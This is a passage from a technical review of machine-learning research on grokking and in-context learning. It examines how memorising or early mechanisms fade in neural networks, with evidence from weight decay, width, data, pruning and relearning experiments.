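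Training with StableMax or the corrected softmax has no such built-in decay, so something else must favour the general solution. The main candidate is a bias of gradient descent. For networks whose output scales with a power of their parameters, theorists have proved that training on a classification task makes the parameters grow without limit, while their direction tends towards a solution of a margin-maximisation problem. The margin is the right answer's lead on the hardest training example, relative to the size of the parameters. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. *The Geometry of Grokking* describes a drift towards lower norm in training with decay, but margin maximisation can favour an efficient solution while the norm rises.

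*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) reports experiments in which two-layer networks still grokked without weight decay, but the transition was no longer sharp. With large initial weights and weak decay, the theory predicts an abrupt switch at a time inversely proportional to the decay strength.

The two-weight competition model suggests why the bias is slow to act. Without upkeep, the slow mechanism's strength is proportional to the fast one's raised to the power $k_S/k_F$, the ratio of their speeds. Under cross-entropy both keep growing, so the one with the higher gain eventually dominates the output. Suppose the higher-gain mechanism has four times the gain of the other, but a strength of only 1 when the other is at 5. Their strengths become equal at about 8.5, when the combined lead is 17. Reaching that lead takes several thousand times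 as long as reaching the initial combined lead of 6, and a lead of 17 is just beyond the 32-bit limit (own calculation).

In this model, the less efficient mechanism never loses strength. The more efficient one outgrows it under margin maximisation but doesn't suppress it. Real networks with shared weights could behave differently. Prieto and colleagues tracked accuracy and total norm, which can't show whether the memorising mechanism itself weakened.

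Squared loss needs a different explanation, because it sets a target for each logit, and scaling up a correct output makes it overshoot that target. Prieto and colleagues think this is why earlier studies saw shallow networks grok under squared loss without regularisation. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies squared loss with decay and concludes, much as Tian does, that the residual left by decay drives the learning of new features. It also notes that the slow process behind grokking depends on the loss and the optimiser, so one experiment without decay can't settle the role of norm in general.

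### Width and depth

If ICL fades because the network has too little room for both strategies, a larger network should keep it longer. Singh and colleagues tested this by widening the network, so that each position carries more numbers between layers. Wider networks reached a higher peak of ICL and then lost it more slowly.

They pointed out that wider networks might keep ICL longer simply because extra width makes them better at it. To check, they trained networks of different widths on either data that required ICL or data that required recall. Width consistently improved recall but did not consistently improve ICL. They concluded that wider networks keep ICL longer because the two strategies interfere less with each other.

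This is some of the better evidence for a shortage of space. If the mechanisms were linked only by the shared output, a change that improves recall should have made ICL fade sooner, but ICL faded more slowly. The control is imperfect because the ICL-only data used two labels, 0 and 1, whereas the main task had 1,600. Extra width might help a network copy one of 1,600 labels without helping it much to choose between two.

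Park and colleagues found the opposite, with a wider network favouring the memorising solution. Widening a network usually enlarges both the signal that all the mechanisms share and the layers that store associations. A larger shared signal should reduce interference, while larger layers make memorising easier, so the net effect may depend on the task.

Singh and colleagues found no consistent effect of depth. ICL faded at a similar rate in networks of different depths, and it peaked lower with 18 layers than with 12. Extra layers add attention heads and MLPs but don't widen the signal passed between layers. Together with the width result, this suggests that space in the signal was scarcer than heads (own inference). Disabling three heads in the group's smaller 2025 network also did not speed up the fading. But depth also affects learning speed and the relation between norm and logits, and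 these effects could have cancelled any benefit from the extra layers.

Comparisons of architectures in grokking have similar problems. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the reported gap in speed between transformers and MLPs to differences in optimiser and regularisation. It also finds that the effect of depth is not monotonic, so comparing only two depths could suggest either that depth helps or that it hurts.

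### Changing the data

Changing the training data can make one strategy harder without changing the network. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings, one with 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 drawings of each of 1,600 characters. ICL peaked higher and faded more gently on the dataset with more characters. The number of drawings to memorise was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. The fit–complexity view can explain it, because a larger table of characters and labels is more complex. Slower learning can also explain it, because each character appeared only one eighth as often.

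Uneven character frequencies had a similar effect. When frequency was inversely proportional to rank, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly. When frequency was inversely proportional to the square of rank, the most common characters dominated the data and ICL never appeared.

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of when recall should win over ICL. Its model has a recall predictor, which uses only the item to be labelled, and an in-context predictor, which averages the labels in the input. An averaging gate combines the two, as in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, but here the gate can take a different value for each input, so the model can use recall for common items and ICL for rare ones.

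Recall improves with practice. After $N_x$ examples of an item with $C$ possible labels, its expected loss exceeds the best achievable by roughly

$$\frac{C - 1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000 (own calculation). The in-context predictor can't improve indefinitely if the input contains irrelevant labels, because its attention has limited sharpness. So if recall can achieve a lower loss, it must eventually overtake the in-context predictor. Chan and colleagues prove that a gate trained with a suitable gradient-based method comes close to choosing the better predictor for each input.

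Experiments tested the theory on a two-layer transformer with ten classes of noisy vectors, five common and five rare. Each input had one labelled example, which came from the right class 90% of the time. The number of distinct training examples ranged from 64 to about a million, but training always lasted 50,000 steps, so longer training could not explain the differences. In-context learning (ICL) disappeared as the number of examples grew, and it disappeared sooner for common classes. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 preserved ICL for longer. With twice as much noise, ICL did not disappear at all, as the theory predicts for a task in which recall remains unreliable.

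Attention patterns also changed. The first layer attended mostly to the label in the input in a network trained on 1,024 examples, but to the item itself in one trained on about a million. Singh and colleagues later saw a similar shift in first-layer attention within a single run. A conflict over attention would produce this change, but a network that switched strategy for another reason would probably show it too.

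Chan and colleagues also tested a setup in which both strategies can solve the whole task, which is when fading is puzzling. They removed the noise, always included a relevant example and trained for millions of steps. ICL did not fade in the synthetic task. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared completely.

The synthetic result shows that ICL does not have to fade just because recall also works, but it doesn't show which condition protected ICL. Each synthetic input contained only one label, which was always correct, so the network could copy it without matching anything. Each Omniglot input contained two labels, and only one was relevant. The synthetic task therefore removed both the imprecision of matching and the need for attention heads that match. Chan and colleagues could not establish which strategy had the lower achievable loss in either task, so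 they cannot use their theory to make a firm prediction for these tasks.

One result goes against the theory. With very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer lost ICL as the number of examples grew, even though a network trained only for recall never had a lower error than one trained only for ICL. A better fit can't explain why recall replaced ICL here, unless the network trained for ICL had also partly learned recall, which Chan and colleagues think can happen.

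They also describe a cleaner experiment but report only the calculation. Suppose there are two possible labels and noise flips each label with probability $p$. If the example's label and the correct answer are always flipped together, ICL makes no errors and recall has an error rate of $p$. If the flips are independent, recall's error rate is still $p$, but ICL's is $2p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.1$, ICL's error rate goes from 0% to 18% while recall's stays at 10%. Only the correlation between the example's label and the correct answer changes, so this would test directly whether relative fit determines which strategy survives.

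In a language model, the effect was less clear-cut. Chan and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on where eight people live, then gave it prompts that placed each person in an invented city. The original model always answered with the invented city. The trained model gave the memorised city in two of the eight cases and a garbled name in two more. Memorised answers can evidently override information in the prompt, but this test doesn't distinguish outgrowing from suppression.

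### Erasing the stored answers

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) intervened directly on the slow mechanism. In their task, a small language model must decide whether a word is a noun or an adjective. The model can infer this from the word's position in a short sentence, or store the answer in the word's embedding. One word in ten can be either, so relying only on stored answers gives at most 95% accuracy.

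They distinguish ordinary ICL from structural ICL, which still works when a random embedding replaces the word's own, leaving the model nothing to recall about the word. Structural ICL appeared early and then vanished at every distribution of word frequencies they tried, although ordinary ICL usually survived. Structural ICL also rose and fell in MultiBERTs, a set of published language models with saved copies from throughout training.

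When Anand and colleagues reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, a procedure called active forgetting, structural ICL persisted and the preference for recall disappeared. This is strong evidence that ICL does not fade just because training continues. But the resets also in effect changed the training data, because the network was repeatedly trained on words with random embeddings, and the test for structural ICL measures performance on such words.

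A second procedure, temporary forgetting, partly separates these effects. Anand and colleagues stopped the resets after a chosen number of steps and then trained normally. The network learned to use recall for common words but kept using structural ICL for rare and unseen ones. They could shift the balance between the two strategies by changing when the resets stopped.

In the competition equations, two mechanisms can coexist if each fits something that the other can't. Structural ICL can fit the ambiguous words, which recall can't classify reliably. But ordinary training included the same ambiguous words, and structural ICL faded anyway. So the order in which the mechanisms develop must also matter, as it does in models where a mechanism has to pass a threshold to survive (own inference).

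An L2 penalty did not preserve structural ICL, so Singh and colleagues' success with the same penalty may not extend to inputs the network has not learned to represent.

Musat and colleagues offer a more precise way to intervene. Their two-layer transformer performs only ICL when it keeps just the three weight directions that ICL requires, and only recall when it keeps just the one that recall requires. When they trained only the coefficients of these four directions, the strategies emerged much as they did in the full network. If the same method worked in a network where ICL fades, researchers could hold recall at a chosen strength and see how ICL changes, without altering the data, the width or the decay.

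### Predictions and results

Most of the tests change at least two things that could affect fading:

| Change | Prediction | Result | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on the whole network | Norm: the mechanism that needs less norm survives, even if it came first | ICL persists at moderate strengths but fades at zero and at high strengths | Step sizes under Adam |
| Decay on MLP layers or image encoder only | Norm, shared output and shared parts: ICL lasts longer | ICL fades less | Weakens recall, which leaves more residual for ICL |
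| Decay on attention layers only | Norm: little protection for ICL | ICL still fades | Weakens anything else that uses attention |
| No decay, softmax rounding corrected | Explicit norm penalty alone: no grokking. Margin maximisation: generalisation continues | Test accuracy reaches 85% instead of falling to 23% | Nothing in the loss; removes the oversized steps |
| No decay, StableMax | Same as for corrected rounding | Grokking while the norm grows | Leaves a much larger residual |
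| No decay, ⊥Grad | Growing logits cause the delay: no delay | Fast generalisation | Holds the total norm almost constant |
| Wider signal between layers | Shortage of space: ICL lasts longer. Shared output: ICL fades sooner, because recall improves | ICL lasts longer | Improves recall and adds parameters |
| More layers | Shortage of heads: ICL lasts longer | No consistent effect | Learning speed and the norm needed for a given logit |
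| More characters, same number of drawings | Fit against complexity: a later switch | ICL fades more gently | Each character appears less often |
| More noise in the inputs | Better fit wins: ICL lasts longer | ICL persists with synthetic data but not with very noisy drawings | Slows the learning of recall |
| One example, always relevant | Better fit wins: no fading if ICL fits as well as recall | No fading | Removes the need to match |
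| Regular resets of the embeddings | Any coupling to recall: ICL lasts longer | Structural ICL persists | Trains the network on random embeddings |

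## Whether the fast mechanism is removed or only outvoted

Most of the experiments that change one resource assess the fast mechanism's strength from the network's answers. A few studies measure it more directly by deleting part of the output, tracking the weights of individual neurons, or removing the winning mechanism and testing what the rest of the network can still do. In some networks, they find that the fast mechanism is suppressed. In others, it still works or has become part of the mechanism that replaced it.

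### Memorisation weakens before clean-up

Nanda and colleagues expect a memorising solution to be spread across all frequencies, so deleting the few frequencies that the rotation circuit uses should barely affect it. The loss after that deletion, which they call excluded loss, therefore tracks the absolute strength of memorisation rather than its share of the output.

It also detects weakening that doesn't change accuracy. Suppose memorisation gives the right answer the same logit lead over each of the 112 wrong ones. If the lead drops from 10 to 5, accuracy stays perfect but the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.56. With no lead, the loss is 4.73 (own calculation).

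Excluded loss fell while the network memorised, rose the whole time the rotation circuit was forming, and levelled off during clean-up. Training loss stayed flat throughout the rise, so the rotation circuit was taking over the training sums as memorisation weakened.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the network completes a general circuit and then removes the memorising components. That is how the process ends, but the excluded loss shows that memorisation had been weakening for thousands of epochs before clean-up. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found that memorisation also weakened while the general circuit was forming in networks trained on other group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In those networks, excluded loss kept rising during clean-up as well.

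Even if memorisation was already weak, test accuracy jumped only during clean-up because what remained of it still interfered with unseen sums. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the network generalised earlier in training than the full network did. So for a while the slow mechanism was outvoted, at least on test inputs. During clean-up, the squared weights fell sharply and the remaining weights concentrated on a few frequencies.

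A small residue remained even after this. Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the finished network cut its loss by 70%, equivalent to raising the right answer's lead by about 1.2, from roughly 20 (own calculation). Varma and colleagues' simulation also predicts a residue, but the one observed here could be either leftover memorisation or a by-product of the rotation circuit.

Excluded loss also can't show which weights training erased and which it reshaped into part of the rotation circuit. If He and colleagues are right that the memorising network is already a noisy version of the final one, much of the change could be reshaping.

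Without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise. But the rotation circuit apparently didn't form either, so this run doesn't show whether memorisation would have survived next to a strong competitor.

### Neurons that die out

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) measured the weights directly in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Their inputs are strings of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three particular entries. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, with weight decay. The network fitted the training examples first and generalised abruptly much later.

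They found which neurons mattered by removing those with the smallest incoming weights until removing any more would have changed a prediction. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude as the network generalised. The final group had six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. These sizes match two known ways to compute the product of three entries, although a four-neuron solution also exists.

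Merrill and colleagues tracked both absolute strength and share. A neuron's weight norm measures its absolute strength, because a neuron whose weights are all close to zero contributes almost nothing, whatever the other neurons do. Neurons that were active during memorisation grew slightly before the transition, then decayed to almost nothing. The neurons that later dominated were inactive during memorisation and then grew rapidly. Most of the other neurons ended near zero.

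The other measure is how often a group of neurons, on its own, gives the same answer as the full network on test inputs. At the transition, the small group's agreement rose and the remaining neurons' agreement fell. Merrill and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of competition, but it would happen even if memorisation kept its full strength. Once the full network answers every test input correctly, a mechanism that has only memorised the training examples can agree with it only by chance (own inference). The norms are therefore much better evidence of suppression.

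The pruning shows that six or eight neurons are enough to reproduce the network's predictions. It doesn't test what the other neurons could do alone on the training examples, though their small norms suggest they could do very little.

The loss function may have made suppression easier. Merrill and colleagues used hinge loss,

$$\ell = \max(0,\; 1 - f(x)\,y)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output and $y$ is the right answer, +1 or −1. The loss is exactly zero once the output is beyond 1 in the right direction. If the small group achieves this alone, the other neurons get no push from the example and weight decay shrinks them unopposed (own inference). Under cross-entropy a small push would remain.

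They also caution that the early mechanism is "not exactly memorizing". In a separate experiment, a transformer learning modular addition scored above chance on unseen sums before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On division, where order matters, early test accuracy was close to zero.

Falling weights don't always mean that a competitor has lost. *MINAR* (2026) examines a network trained on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. The network generalised by about epoch 1,000, and a penalty on the absolute size of its weights then kept shrinking the circuit. The final, smaller circuit did not work on its own until about epoch 3,000. The connections lost during that time had been necessary to the general solution, so training had refined one mechanism rather than removed a rival.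 Merrill and colleagues make a stronger case that a competitor lost, because they identified the neurons that dominated during memorisation and followed them.

### Training on wrong answers

In ordinary grokking, memorisation and the general rule give the same answer on every training example. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, made the answers differ by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. Their main network has 500 hidden neurons and learns addition modulo 97. It trained on half of all the sums, with random labels on 35% of those examples (about 1,650). The network can reproduce the random labels only by memorising them, but it needs the rule to answer sums it hasn't seen.

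They classified neurons by how periodic their weights are, using the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If $c_k$ is the size of frequency component $k$ in a neuron's weights, then

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k c_k^4}{\big(\sum_k c_k^2\big)^2}$$

A neuron's inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when one frequency dominates, as the general solution requires, and low when many contribute. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same number doesn't change its IPR. Counting high- and low-IPR neurons therefore shows what share of the neurons each type makes up, but not how strong each type is.

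Without regularisation, the network that Doshi and colleagues trained memorised the wrong labels and also answered nearly all the test sums correctly. When they removed neurons starting with the lowest IPR, the network lost the wrong labels but kept the rule. When they started with the highest IPR, it lost the rule first and kept the wrong labels. So the two mechanisms coexisted in largely separate neurons, which the competition equations allow when each mechanism fits something the other can't.

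Weight decay changed the outcome:

| Weight decay | Unseen sums | Wrong training labels | Effect of removing the periodic neurons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Memorised | Network still reproduces them |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Partly memorised | Network reproduces more of them |
| 15 | Nearly all correct | Not reproduced; the network gives the true sum | Very little recovery |

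At a weight decay of 5, pruning the periodic neurons restored memorisation without any further training. The memorising neurons still stored some of the wrong labels, but the periodic neurons had been outvoting them. This is direct evidence of outgrowing. Doshi and colleagues chose which neurons to prune by inverse participation ratio (IPR) and did not train the pruned network to reproduce the labels, so the procedure can't have created the memorisation.

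At a decay of 15, removing the winning mechanism revealed almost nothing, because few low-IPR neurons remained, but a trace was still visible in the logits. On examples with wrong labels, both the true sum and the wrong label stood out from the other answers, although the wrong label's peak was much lower. The two peaks were about equal at a decay of 5, and the wrong label's peak was higher with no decay.

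The table compares separate networks, so it doesn't show how one network changes over time, but the training curves do. With regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both training and test data, then unlearned the wrong labels. Training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about the share of correct labels, 65% in the main experiment. Together with the pruning result, this order is good evidence that strong decay suppresses memorisation after the rule has formed.

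This removal is harsher than in ordinary grokking, because the network lost a correct fit to a third of its training examples. With clean labels, no examples can be fit only by memorisation, so weaker decay may be enough to eliminate it (own inference). When decay was too strong, at 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it too, as its weights collapsed.

### Turned down or converted

Two other forms of regularisation stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had much the same effect as weight decay. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the periodic solution still works when neurons are missing because several neurons share each frequency, while memorisation lacks this redundancy.

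They describe both weight decay and dropout as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. The hidden layer keeps its 500 neurons, so a shift towards high IPR means that training reshaped neurons instead of deleting them. The memorising mechanism is largely gone, but the generalising one uses the same neurons.

Batch normalisation worked differently. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard size and then multiplies it by a trained number, the gain. The low-IPR neurons remained after the network stopped reproducing wrong labels, but they had smaller gains than the periodic ones. The smaller gains suppressed their contribution to the output, though the weights that did the memorising may have been intact. Setting all the gains to the same value would test this without retraining.

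Even in these networks, the two groups of neurons were not fully independent. The periodic solution produces unwanted terms along with the right answer, and with little or no weight decay the low-IPR neurons help to cancel them. Removing those neurons hardly affects test accuracy but does affect test loss, so pruning removes some support for the general rule along with the memorised labels.

The two mechanisms can be harder to separate in larger models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers in reasoning tasks. When it removed the signals for an intermediate result, such as the name of a singer in a question about that singer's mother, memorisation of the wrong answers got worse, although those answers don't follow from the intermediate result. Memorisation in these models therefore builds on the reasoning mechanism, and disabling that mechanism to reveal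 memorisation could damage both.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a similar limit in language models trained on repeated text. Removing the neurons linked to a memorised passage only partly worked, and ordinary passages were much harder to remove than planted test sequences known as canaries. The paper contrasts this with wrong labels, which networks memorise in a distinct phase of training. Doshi and colleagues' clean separation may therefore depend on the artificial labels.

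### Recovering an early mechanism by pruning

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) recovered bigram prediction from fully trained language models. A bigram prediction guesses the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone. Language models rely heavily on these predictions early in training and later use more of the text.

Chang and Bergen froze each model's weights and trained a mask that kept some and set the others to zero. They then correlated the remaining network's loss on each token with the loss from true bigram predictions. For Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.63 for the full model and 0.99 for the best subnetwork. A subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters reached 0.96.

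The early behaviour became slightly harder to extract. With a budget of 500,000 parameters, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. The correlation peaked more than 2,000 steps after the full model was most bigram-like, so the model's bigram predictions kept improving after its output had begun to move away from them.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model severely damaged the model's predictions, so later mechanisms evidently depend on it, and neither "outgrown" nor "suppressed" describes it well. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly repurposed the subnetwork's weights for more refined predictions.

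*The Heuristic Core* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. It pruned a pretrained language model several times with different random seeds. The resulting subnetworks performed alike on familiar data but generalised differently, as they might if the model contained separate competing solutions. However, they all shared a set of heads that compute simple features. The full model generalises by adding heads that build on these features rather than replace them.

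Training a mask can create some of the behaviour the mask is meant to reveal, a weakness that Doshi and colleagues' procedure avoids. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) defends the method on the grounds that a mask learns little of the task by itself. But Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, particularly when those models were given trained embeddings. Correlations were lower at random initialisation, so training contributed something. Only the improvement over a random-weight baseline is evidence that a mechanism survived.

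The same applies when researchers search one network for two rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) searches for a rule based on word order and one based on grammatical structure, training a mask for each on different data. A mask trained to produce the early rule needs a comparison with a network that never learned that rule.

### Why quick relearning is weak evidence

Another way to look for a faded mechanism is to retrain the network briefly on data that favour it. If the ability returns faster than it first appeared, the mechanism may have been there all along, but the faster return does not prove it.

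In the worked example of competition, the fast mechanism can still recover quickly after it has been almost completely suppressed. By time 200, it has fallen from about 0.8 to 0.04. If we remove the slow mechanism at that point, the fast one returns to 0.4 in 3.7 units of time, less than half the 8.4 it originally needed to get there from its starting strength of 0.001 (own calculation). By time 250, it is so weak that recovery would take longer than the original learning.

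A network can also quickly learn a mechanism it never had. The second layer in Singh and colleagues' CIWL-only run had never supported ICL, yet copies of that layer saved partway through the run helped a new network get past its long stall in learning ICL. A network that relearns a mechanism quickly may likewise have kept only some useful parts of it.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the fast mechanism is gone, either. Even if much of it survives, retraining strengthens it only a little when the slow mechanism still answers the retraining examples correctly, because little error remains to correct (own inference).

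A better test disables the slow mechanism and measures the fast one before any retraining. If the fast mechanism was only outvoted, it should work immediately. If retraining is necessary, the network should be compared with one that has the slow mechanism but never learned the fast one. Any extra speed in relearning would then be due to what the fast mechanism left behind.

### Sorting the cases

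The direct measurements support different verdicts:

| Fading mechanism | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums, Nanda and colleagues | Excluded loss rises | Suppressed, with a possible residue |
| Early neurons in the parity task, Merrill and colleagues | Their weight norms fall towards zero | Suppressed |
| Wrong labels at a decay of 5, Doshi and colleagues | More return when the periodic neurons are removed | At least partly outgrown |
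| Wrong labels at a decay of 15, Doshi and colleagues | Very few return | Suppressed, with neurons reused |
| Wrong labels under batch normalisation, Doshi and colleagues | Memorising neurons remain but have low gains | Output suppressed, neurons kept |
| Bigram prediction, Chang and Bergen | A mask recovers it, and removing it harms the model | Reused |
| ICL, Singh and colleagues | Accuracy falls on labels that recall can't supply | Suppressed, with the second layer reused |

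ICL was only partly removed. Its first-layer part was lost, but CIWL kept using its second-layer part. Restoring the first layer and embedding from earlier in training brought ICL back without retraining, but those weights supplied the lost part, so the result shows only that the second layer was still compatible with ICL.
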